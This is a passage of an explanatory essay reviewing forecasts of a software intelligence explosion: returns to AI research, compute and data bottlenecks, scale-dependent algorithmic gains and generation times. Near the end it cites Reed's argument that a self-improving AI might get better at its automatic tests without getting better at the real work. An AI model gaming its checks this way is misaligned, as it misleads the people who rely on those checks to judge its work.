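The final estimate is close to the original 1.4 only because large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel. Davidson and Houlden base some corrections on evidence. They lower one figure from 3 to 1.7 using OpenAI's study of image recognition, in which efficiency at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. Other corrections are mostly judgement, so they give a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the probability that progress at first accelerates at about 60 per cent.

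The simulations give about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. Progress is measured in years at the recent pace, including the gains from additional chips. Three years is about how long it took to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first version of ChatGPT.

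The 60 per cent figure depends more on the initial speed-up than on the feedback loop that follows. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is that software progress becomes eight times faster as soon as AI takes over the research. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so a constant eightfold speed-up would already give about four years of overall progress in one year. With their median exponents, the feedback loop adds little to this at first, because each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. The eightfold assumption rests partly on a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times.

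Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far software could improve before it reached a ceiling. They compare an AI's training with a human lifetime of learning, which takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations. If training the first AI that can automate research takes 10²⁸ operations, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient. They widen this to a range of 100 to a million times, because both numbers are uncertain.

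Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. The largest gain on their list comes from training on more data. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of information in 30 years, whereas the usual rule for language models is about 20 pieces of data per connection. If that rule applied to brains, a system trained on more data could match one with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. AI could also learn from better material, share what it learns directly between copies, and use learning methods that brain cells cannot carry out. Multiplying these gains together gives between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. They lower this to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap.

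Together with the gap between AI and human learning, this leaves room for training to become between a million (10⁶) and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gave a somewhat higher earlier estimate of 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, partly because it started from an AI that needed ten times as much computation to train. Both ranges are far above any recorded gain. One study that Tadepalli cites found that training language models became about 7,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

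The ceiling affects progress long before software reaches it. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 10¹¹ times the starting efficiency, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance on a logarithmic scale, when training has become about 70 times as efficient. Progress then slows, although software could still improve a great deal. They acknowledge that r could fall much sooner, or hold up until software is close to the ceiling.

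### Tadepalli's two conditions

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, with people doing the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI does on its tasks with a given amount of computing power. The tasks complement one another, so excellent code does not make up for a badly chosen experiment. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. No one has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61,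 a value from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy.

If AI can do a share α of the tasks and L is the amount of human labour, the most research that the laboratory could produce with unlimited AI labour is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.61, the exponent is 1/0.39, about 2.56. With half of the tasks automated, the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 5.9 times what the people could do alone. With 90 per cent automated, it is 10^2.56, or about 367 times. If the tasks could not substitute for one another at all, σ would be 0 and the ceilings would be 2 and 10 times, as in Amdahl's law. Even modest substitution makes a very large difference when few human tasks remain.

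A laboratory also needs a lot of AI labour to get near these ceilings. Tadepalli's formula gives the following amounts of research, as multiples of what the human staff could do alone:

| Share of tasks that AI can do | AI labour worth 100 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 367 |

When AI can do 50 per cent of research tasks, further efficiency gains barely speed up research, because the tasks left to humans limit the pace. At 90 per cent, the same gains help a great deal. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. For example, if its chips can do nine times the work of its human staff, total research cannot exceed ten times the human level, no matter how many tasks AI can do.

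Each condition has its own r, which must exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The capability returns are the same measure for the ceiling set by human tasks.

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combines four measures of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The average is about a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns are

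ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07

with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, and assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, based on how long skilled people took to do 96 of METR's tasks. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

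Capability therefore seems to be improving more than fast enough to meet the condition, although the estimate is less reliable than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the estimate of how much work lies in longer tasks depends on those 15. If Tadepalli's lowest estimate of this effect is right, the returns fall to about 1.4. They fall by a similar amount if tasks cannot substitute for one another. If both are true, the returns are about 0.5 and the condition is not met.

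Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent only capability improved fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither did. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too rough for that. The finding that efficiency is usually the obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80 per cent of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

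The four measures of efficiency differ widely. The highest, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, would give returns of about 1.4 by itself. The lowest would give 0.1. It comes from the study that found the 7,000-fold gain, and it counts only the improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, which account for 2.6-fold of the total. If the rest of the gain depended on moving to ever larger machines, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could not repeat it. The same concern led Eth and Davidson to halve their estimate, and here it could make the difference between progress that keeps accelerating and progress that slows down.

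After AI reaches human level, the efficiency condition matters most, because little human work is left to limit the acceleration. Tadepalli's model does not cover full automation, and it represents an AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a more efficient AI. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by much better choices of what to study. This omission could be serious, because one good research direction may be worth more than any number of extra copies of an AI pursuing a bad one.

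### Temporary spurts and shared discoveries

An acceleration that meets these conditions could still be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of building a model than with others, which could produce "growth spurts". By Amdahl's law, an AI that could improve only the steps that use half of the computation could at most double the efficiency of the whole process. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs a model on its chips already uses half of their capacity, research can at most double the code's speed.

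The acceleration could also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and making algorithms more efficient is often one of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps improving at this research, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, but not at most other work. Efficiency gains would then accelerate without producing superintelligence. Narrow progress might eventually spread to other skills, but r > 1 does not guarantee it.

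Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a number similar to the reproduction number of an infectious disease. It compares how much a small gain in AI's research ability helps to produce the next gain with how much harder research has become. Above 1, small gains grow with each round, and below 1 they die away. Hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress is poor evidence that an explosion has begun. An early explosion could also look like ordinary growth. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, similarly warns that gains over a few generations do not show that the acceleration will last, especially if checking each new version becomes more expensive.

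Laboratories can also pass the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory's own feedback loop would die out, but each gain leads to 1.1 further gains in total, so the two together accelerate. Estimates based on a single company could miss this. A laboratory that kept its discoveries secret would slow its rivals, but it would also lose the help it might have had from them.

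Most of the calculations above concern research labour on a fixed stock of chips. They leave out the income from AI that could pay for more chips, and Tadepalli's also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Counting that compute, which has grown faster than the number of researchers, raises the growth of research effort from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year and changes the result, lowering Tadepalli's efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8.

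## Chips and time for experiments

Tadepalli's estimate falls when it includes experimental compute because researchers can't work out from theory which changes will improve an AI. They have to train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. Many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and is cited in an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. A laboratory therefore has to test a promising idea on larger and larger models, and each step takes more chips.

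### What laboratories use their chips for

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024, mostly from press reports of figures that investors had seen. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs for models it released. The other 90 per cent went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

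Much of that $500 million probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that this run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion. Even the highest is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so a large error in these estimates would not change the general picture.

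Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

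In 2024, research outside the final training runs took about two thirds of OpenAI's spending on computing, so Inference Magazine's guess that experiments take 10 per cent of a company's computing power looks much too low. Laboratories evidently depend heavily on experiments, but this also means that an AI that planned them better would make a large share of spending more efficient.

### How far thinking can replace chips

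Economists describe the trade-off between two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to AI research, it is

research output = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour and α is the weight on computing power. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, ρ is negative.

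Set K and L to 1 today, so that output is also 1. Now let labour grow without limit while computing power stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this is

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula gives the following speed-ups:

| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
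| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | No cap |
| 2 | 30 | About 25,000 | No cap |

Small differences in elasticity can determine whether takeoff is fast or slow. Suppose that software efficiency now doubles every six months and that unlimited AI labour immediately raises the pace to its cap. Each doubling then lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, as in Jones's equation when β is 0.4. Ten doublings would take about 10 months if the cap is 32 times today's pace, nearly seven years if it is 4 times, and more than 13 years if it is 2 times.

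The cap also depends on the weights given to computing power and labour. Equal weights mean that 1 per cent more computing power currently helps research as much as 1 per cent more labour. If computing power had a weight of two thirds, the cap at an elasticity of 0.83 would be 7.6 instead of 32.

The best-known estimates of σ come from other industries. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would cap the speed-up at about fivefold. It also reports a wider range of about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap between roughly 2-fold and 100-fold.

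Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover cases where labour per unit of capital varies about twofold, whereas AI could increase it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And firms reorganise over time to use whatever is plentiful, so estimates over longer periods are higher. Factories need years for this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks. He considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. This range is an informed guess, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

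### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies. They first show that AI research can accelerate under the usual condition that r exceeds 1 if σ is above 1, but that if σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort. Progress then keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

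Whitfill and Wu's data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies' response is evidence about σ. If the relative price of computing halves and σ is 0.5, a company buys about 1.4 times as much computing per researcher, so computing takes a smaller share of its budget. If σ is 2.58, the company buys about six times as much per researcher, and the share rises. Whitfill and Wu found that the share had risen, and estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, labour could easily replace computing power, with no cap on the speed-up.

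However, the largest models also grew enormously over the decade. If a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, a laboratory whose chips and largest training run both grow tenfold can do no more useful experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of computing power. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, but the companies had still spent a growing share of their money on them, as companies do when they cannot replace an input. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

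The data are too weak to choose between the two answers. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. They took this ratio from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that research outside the final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method depends on changes over time. But nobody knows whether it did, and a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

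This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, which explains research computing per employee partly by the amount of training computing. The figures for research computing are just the training figures divided by three, so the same quantity appears on both sides of the equation. That probably accounts for much of the estimate's very close fit. The first estimate has better data but leaves out the growth of the models. Whitfill and Wu do show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

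### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various algorithmic improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Most saved less than half, and some saved almost nothing. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would have made training 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure for all the improvements combined was 7.9.

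This is far below the 22,000-fold gain that earlier researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. In 2017 the field began to move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to Transformers, the type behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to an early form of the Transformer.

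The other change that depended on scale was the Chinchilla rule, a new way to divide computation between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. It replaced a rule by Kaplan and colleagues, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a further 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Multiplying the gains from both scale-dependent changes by a 2.6-fold gain from everything that helped equally at every scale gives a total of about 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that total. An earlier version of the study gave the figure of about 7,000 that Tadepalli used.

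If the finding is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries came from just two, whose benefits grew as training runs got larger. Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 for laboratories that kept increasing their training runs. At a fixed and fairly small scale, it would have doubled only about every 13 months, and most of that slower progress would have come from the Transformer.

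The finding depends on a very long extrapolation, though. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and Epoch AI points out that the trends have to hold across about five more orders of magnitude of computation. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data or the further training that models receive after learning from text. Both have become important, and AI has kept improving recently without much growth in training computation. Scale dependence is probably real, but how much of the progress it explains is uncertain.

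### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

Davidson has three main replies to the worry about chips: AI researchers could learn more from small experiments, choose their experiments better, and write more efficient code so that each experiment needs less computing power. Scale dependence affects these replies differently.

Small experiments would have been enough to discover the Transformer. It was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in tiny models, and a researcher who compared a few sizes would have seen its advantage growing. Gundlach and colleagues found the trend this way, although they knew in advance which design to test. But small experiments would not have revealed the value of the Chinchilla rule, which performs about as well as the older rule at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested. Later researchers traced the older rule's error partly to those small sizes. Some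 algorithms might even do worse than existing ones in small models and better in large ones, and a laboratory that relied on small tests would discard them.

There is a good case that choosing experiments better would speed up progress. Because a few changes produced most of the past gains, a researcher who could recognise them early would be extremely valuable. In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one. As a rough estimate from OpenAI's spending, researchers who always knew what would work could skip nearly everything except the final runs, and the same money would pay for about ten times as many of those. AI systems might also have better ideas than people do, and the spending figures don't limit how much that could help.

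A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can still benefit from a new discovery whose value depends on scale. If a company had reached the training runs of 2023 with LSTMs, switching to Transformers would have given it the whole gain of several hundred times without any new chips. But a laboratory with a fixed stock could not rely on growing training runs to make its old discoveries more valuable. Its gains would therefore depend on how often AI researchers found something as important as the Transformer. Human researchers have rarely done so, even with a rapidly growing supply of chips.

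In his most ambitious reply, about efficient code, Davidson denies that experiments are a fixed input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If better software doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research output would double whatever the elasticity, and r above 1 would again be enough for acceleration.

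Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply considerably. In their tests, the switch to Transformers and later refinements cut the compute needed for small training runs about eightfold. For the largest runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch alone cut it 352-fold. If experiments are mostly small, the compute they need falls much more slowly than the compute needed for final runs. If experiments have to be close to the size of the final run, better algorithms do not let a laboratory run more of them, because it would use the same gains to train a more capable model.

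Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments cannot be so important, because the world can run fewer of them than it could ten years ago and progress in algorithms has not slowed. Scale dependence undermines this argument too, because measured progress can continue without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models with the same design, a Transformer that activates only part of its network for each word. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. The second estimate is probably too low, because other studies that Forethought cites find that this design's advantage also increases with scale. But a steady trend in efficiency is still poor evidence that researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate.

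The same facts are also consistent with a more explosive outcome. Forethought notes that if new algorithms become useful at each level of computing power, a laboratory with far more chips than today's might find many that nobody can recognise yet. The slow pace of discovery at small scales would then be weak evidence of the pace at that larger scale.

Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. The Epoch AI essay, which gives more weight to the shortage of chips, puts the chance of a similar gain in software at about 15 per cent. That is within Davidson's range, so they disagree less about the most extreme outcome than their arguments suggest. In the Forethought podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman argue for publishing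 the data that AI companies now keep private and that could settle these questions.

### How long each generation takes

A laboratory with plenty of chips would still have to wait for results. GPT-4.5's final training run lasted three to five and a half months, and more researchers would not have shortened it. Ord uses "generation time" for the time between one AI and the better one it helps build, which depends on what the AI is improving. Rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds, while designing a better training process takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

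The equations in the last section treat improvement as continuous, so they have no generation time. Suppose instead that an AI's capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its current level. Over five generations, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If each generation takes six months, this happens in two and a half years. That is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every point. In the continuous version of the same rule, capability becomes infinite after six months, when the AI that improves in generations would only have reached 2.

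Ord proves that growth in steps can reach infinity by a particular date only if capability grows without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. Generation times can approach zero and still add up to an infinite total. For example, if the first generation takes 6 months, the second 3, the third 2, and the nth 6/n, the first hundred take 31 months and the first million about 86. The total rises without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have passed.

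Halving the generation time each round is fast enough. Suppose that every generation doubles the AI's capability, that the first takes 6 months and that each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

so capability would become infinite at the end of the first year. Ord credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with a version from 1985, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years and the series ends after four.

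Now suppose that no generation can take less than one month:

| Doubling | Finished by month, no minimum | Finished by month, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 11.63 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 11.99 | 17.5 |

The two cases are almost the same until the fourth doubling. After that, the AI with a minimum settles into one doubling a month. Without a minimum, the tenth doubling takes about nine hours, which seems too short for anything that involves training a large model.

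A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but takeoff could still be fast. If capability doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. If each generation needed a training run as long as GPT-4.5's and only doubled capability, the yearly gain would be between about 5-fold and 17-fold. If capability is measured by effective compute, that is close to the recent growth of tenfold a year. A much faster takeoff would require each generation to more than double capability or take less time.

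With a fixed stock of chips, those two goals compete. A training run that lasts 10 days performs a tenth of the calculations of one that lasts 100 days. If researchers make training ten times as efficient, they can produce an equally capable model in 10 days or a better one in 100. A laboratory could also improve an existing model with further training or better tools. Ord expects the quickest of these improvement cycles to run out of gains soon if the underlying model stays the same.

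Experiments also set a minimum time for research, because researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. Suppose an idea has to pass tests that last 1, 3, 9 and 27 days, one after another. The tests take 40 days whether there are a hundred researchers or a million. With enough chips, the extra researchers could test other ideas at the same time, though some would duplicate one another's work.

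Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would first accelerate as AI took over more of the research and shortened the time each generation took. Once that time could not fall any further, progress would continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate before levelling off as AI approached some limit on its ability. Monthly growth that rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and so on would never reach infinity, though growth in the first phase might look as if it were heading there. Because so much depends on the generation time, Ord suggests governments could require leading laboratories to report it, particularly for the two main stages of training.

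## Bandwidth and data

An AI that improves itself needs information as well as chips. Sceptics of a fast takeoff often describe the difficulty of getting that information as a "bandwidth" problem, but they use the word for several limits, which would slow different activities.

### What bandwidth means

Bandwidth can mean how much data an AI takes in from the world and sends back. It hardly matters for text, since language models already read far faster than people. It matters more for an AI that has to see, hear and move, because cameras and other sensors produce much more data than a keyboard. Too little bandwidth of this kind would slow robotics and laboratory science more than AI research, which happens mostly on computers.

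Bandwidth also means how fast data move inside the machines. To produce each word, the chips running a simple language model have to read all of its parameters from memory. If the parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes and the chips can together read 20,000 gigabytes a second, each copy of the model can't write more than 20 words a second, however fast the chips calculate. The chips can use each reading for many copies at once, so slow memory limits the speed of each copy more than the number of copies.

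Training has a similar problem, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. Suppose one step takes eight seconds of calculation and two seconds of exchanging data. Doubling the number of chips cuts the calculation to four seconds, but if the exchange still takes two, the step is only 1.67 times faster. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data could take up most of the training time as models grow. Laboratories would then gain less and less from extra chips unless engineers found better ways to connect them.

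Finally, people and AIs have to inform one another. Copies of an AI can do this very quickly, and Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that talks to every employee. People are much slower. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 in an eight-hour day. If 10,000 AI researchers each wrote a 500-word report every day, about 42 people would have to read full-time to keep up. This would slow any decision that people insist on understanding first, even if they were able to judge superhuman work.

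### Kilobytes and megabytes

In 2023 a contributor to an online forum argued that the first kind of bandwidth would delay takeoff. A written description of a scene takes a few kilobytes, but a video of it takes megabytes, and a person who was there would also have smells, feelings and memories of earlier encounters. The contributor concluded that general intelligence would need input and output at least a few orders of magnitude greater than a language model's, and therefore far more computing power, which was already scarce.

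Commenters questioned both steps. Software can turn a camera image into a list of objects and their positions in real time. A list of 50 objects at 40 bytes each takes 2 kilobytes, about as much as a page of text. A smaller specialised system can also control a robot's movements, so that the general AI only has to give commands. Computing power doesn't have to rise in step with input either, because an AI can discard most of a video early and analyse only the rest.

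Compression loses information, and a list of objects might leave out the crack in a pipe that a repairer needs to see. But a narrow channel can be useful. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep concepts partly because they can communicate so little at a time. Text is full of these concepts, which may be why language models could learn so much from it despite its low bandwidth.

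The forum argument now looks weak when applied to intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. These systems learned mainly from text and code. The Transformer design also works for images, sound and robot control, so giving an AI more senses did not require an entirely new kind of network.

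The argument is stronger for physical work, such as repairing a boiler. Even there, it is mainly a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive later, and it provides little evidence about how fast AI would improve afterwards.

### The data wall

A shortage of data is a more serious problem. According to Forethought, today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. Under the usual rule of about 20 pieces of text for each parameter, a model twice as large needs twice as much text, so training it takes four times as much computation. If the computation used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the text they needed would double every year, which is about a thousandfold increase in a decade.

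People don't write anywhere near that fast. Genewein and colleagues cite a forecast that developers could run out of suitable human text within this decade, though images, sound and especially video might last longer.

Other data do not exist yet and can be collected only at human speed. An AI learning to carry out year-long business plans has to wait a year to find out whether a plan worked. Trying a thousand plans at once gives it a thousand results after a year, but none after a month. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the publication *Transformer*, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because safety limited how quickly developers could experiment on real roads.

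Developers have several ways round these shortages. Self-play, which AlphaZero used, works where an AI can play against itself and the rules determine who won. Simulations let an AI practise on invented tasks, and more computing power gives it more practice. In reinforcement learning, developers reward an AI for successful attempts, often using a program to check its answers. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts yield about ten correct solutions. The program discards the rest, and the next model can learn from the correct ones.

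When a model trains on its own checked output, the new information comes from the checker. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models stop improving, and can get worse, if developers simply keep training them on their own output. Ordinary use also provides new information, because millions of people bring AI systems new problems and react to the answers. A developer can use extra computation to improve those answers, then train the next model on the results.

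Producing training data takes money and expertise. Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use about 20 per cent of their computing power to generate data. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples for its AI. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that there are too few top experts to hire and that rushing the work would "just produce slop". An AI as good as those experts could do much of this work itself, so the shortage of experts is more likely to delay human-level AI than to slow progress after it.

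### Davidson's case

The fullest argument that data would not prevent a fast takeoff is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson. He accepts that data might delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code for AI to learn from but few examples of how good researchers decide what to try. But he would be surprised if, once AI has taken over the research, data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

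Davidson worries least about the amount of data. With a fixed stock of chips, training runs don't get larger, so they don't need more and more text. Better algorithms also need less data for the same performance, and a laboratory can reuse the same data across experiments.

More data would still matter for how far software could eventually improve, because Davidson and Houlden's estimate of that limit relies heavily on it. The Forethought podcast on bottlenecks describes the ideal learner behind the estimate as a honeybee-sized brain that learns for a million years. James Tillman doubts the estimate, and a million years of useful experience would be hard to find.

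The quality of data worries Davidson more. Developers have so far improved it largely by finding or buying the best work people can produce. An AI better than every expert would have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training its successor on the answer.

New techniques would bring another problem, which he calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. A technique AI invented last week would have no such literature, so AI would at first be worse at using it. The laboratory could have AI write thousands of examples, or develop a learning method that needs fewer.

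Davidson argues that these delays would lengthen every step, but progress would still accelerate. In his example, an AI would otherwise take 4 months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. With the delays, the two steps might take 6 and 1.5 months. The takeoff would last 7.5 months instead of 5, but the second step would still be much shorter than the first.

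This works only if the slowdown from data problems doesn't grow much from one step to the next. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, each doubling in efficiency initially takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. If data problems added 4 per cent more to the length of each successive doubling, perhaps because harder problems take longer to check, the doublings would get slightly longer instead of shorter. Davidson gives reasons to expect the slowdown to stay constant, but doesn't measure it.

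He also acknowledges that much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, estimates of r based on that record may be too high, because AI could not keep drawing on human expertise in the same way. But data in many fields are already close to the best people can produce, and if progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study's argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data.

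### Learning everyone else's job

An AI that had become superhuman at AI research would still have to learn most other jobs. Davidson expects this to be quick, because the intelligence explosion would produce better ways of learning. A way of learning can work beyond the area it was developed in. AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, people use learning abilities that evolved on the savannah to do string theory.

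Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give AI more than 300 years of experience in each. Companies might refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over rivals. He replies that an AI developer could pay them generously, or promise to use their data only for an AI that works for them. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

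The most serious objection comes from *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), which argues that learning from fewer examples doesn't help if there are no examples. For most tasks, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Reed also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. An AI can't tell whether a simulated negotiation is realistic if it has never observed a real one, and nobody knows what customers will choose until they choose. Automatic tests are unreliable even in programming. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on a well-known benchmark. An AI that improved itself in isolation might therefore get better at its tests without getting much better at the work.

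Recording workers, as Davidson describes, would partly address this, because it would supply the missing examples after four months. Reed expects the process to take much longer. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, an AI would need months of recordings before it could start, and its first attempt would fail. He thinks such setbacks would add several years to a takeoff.

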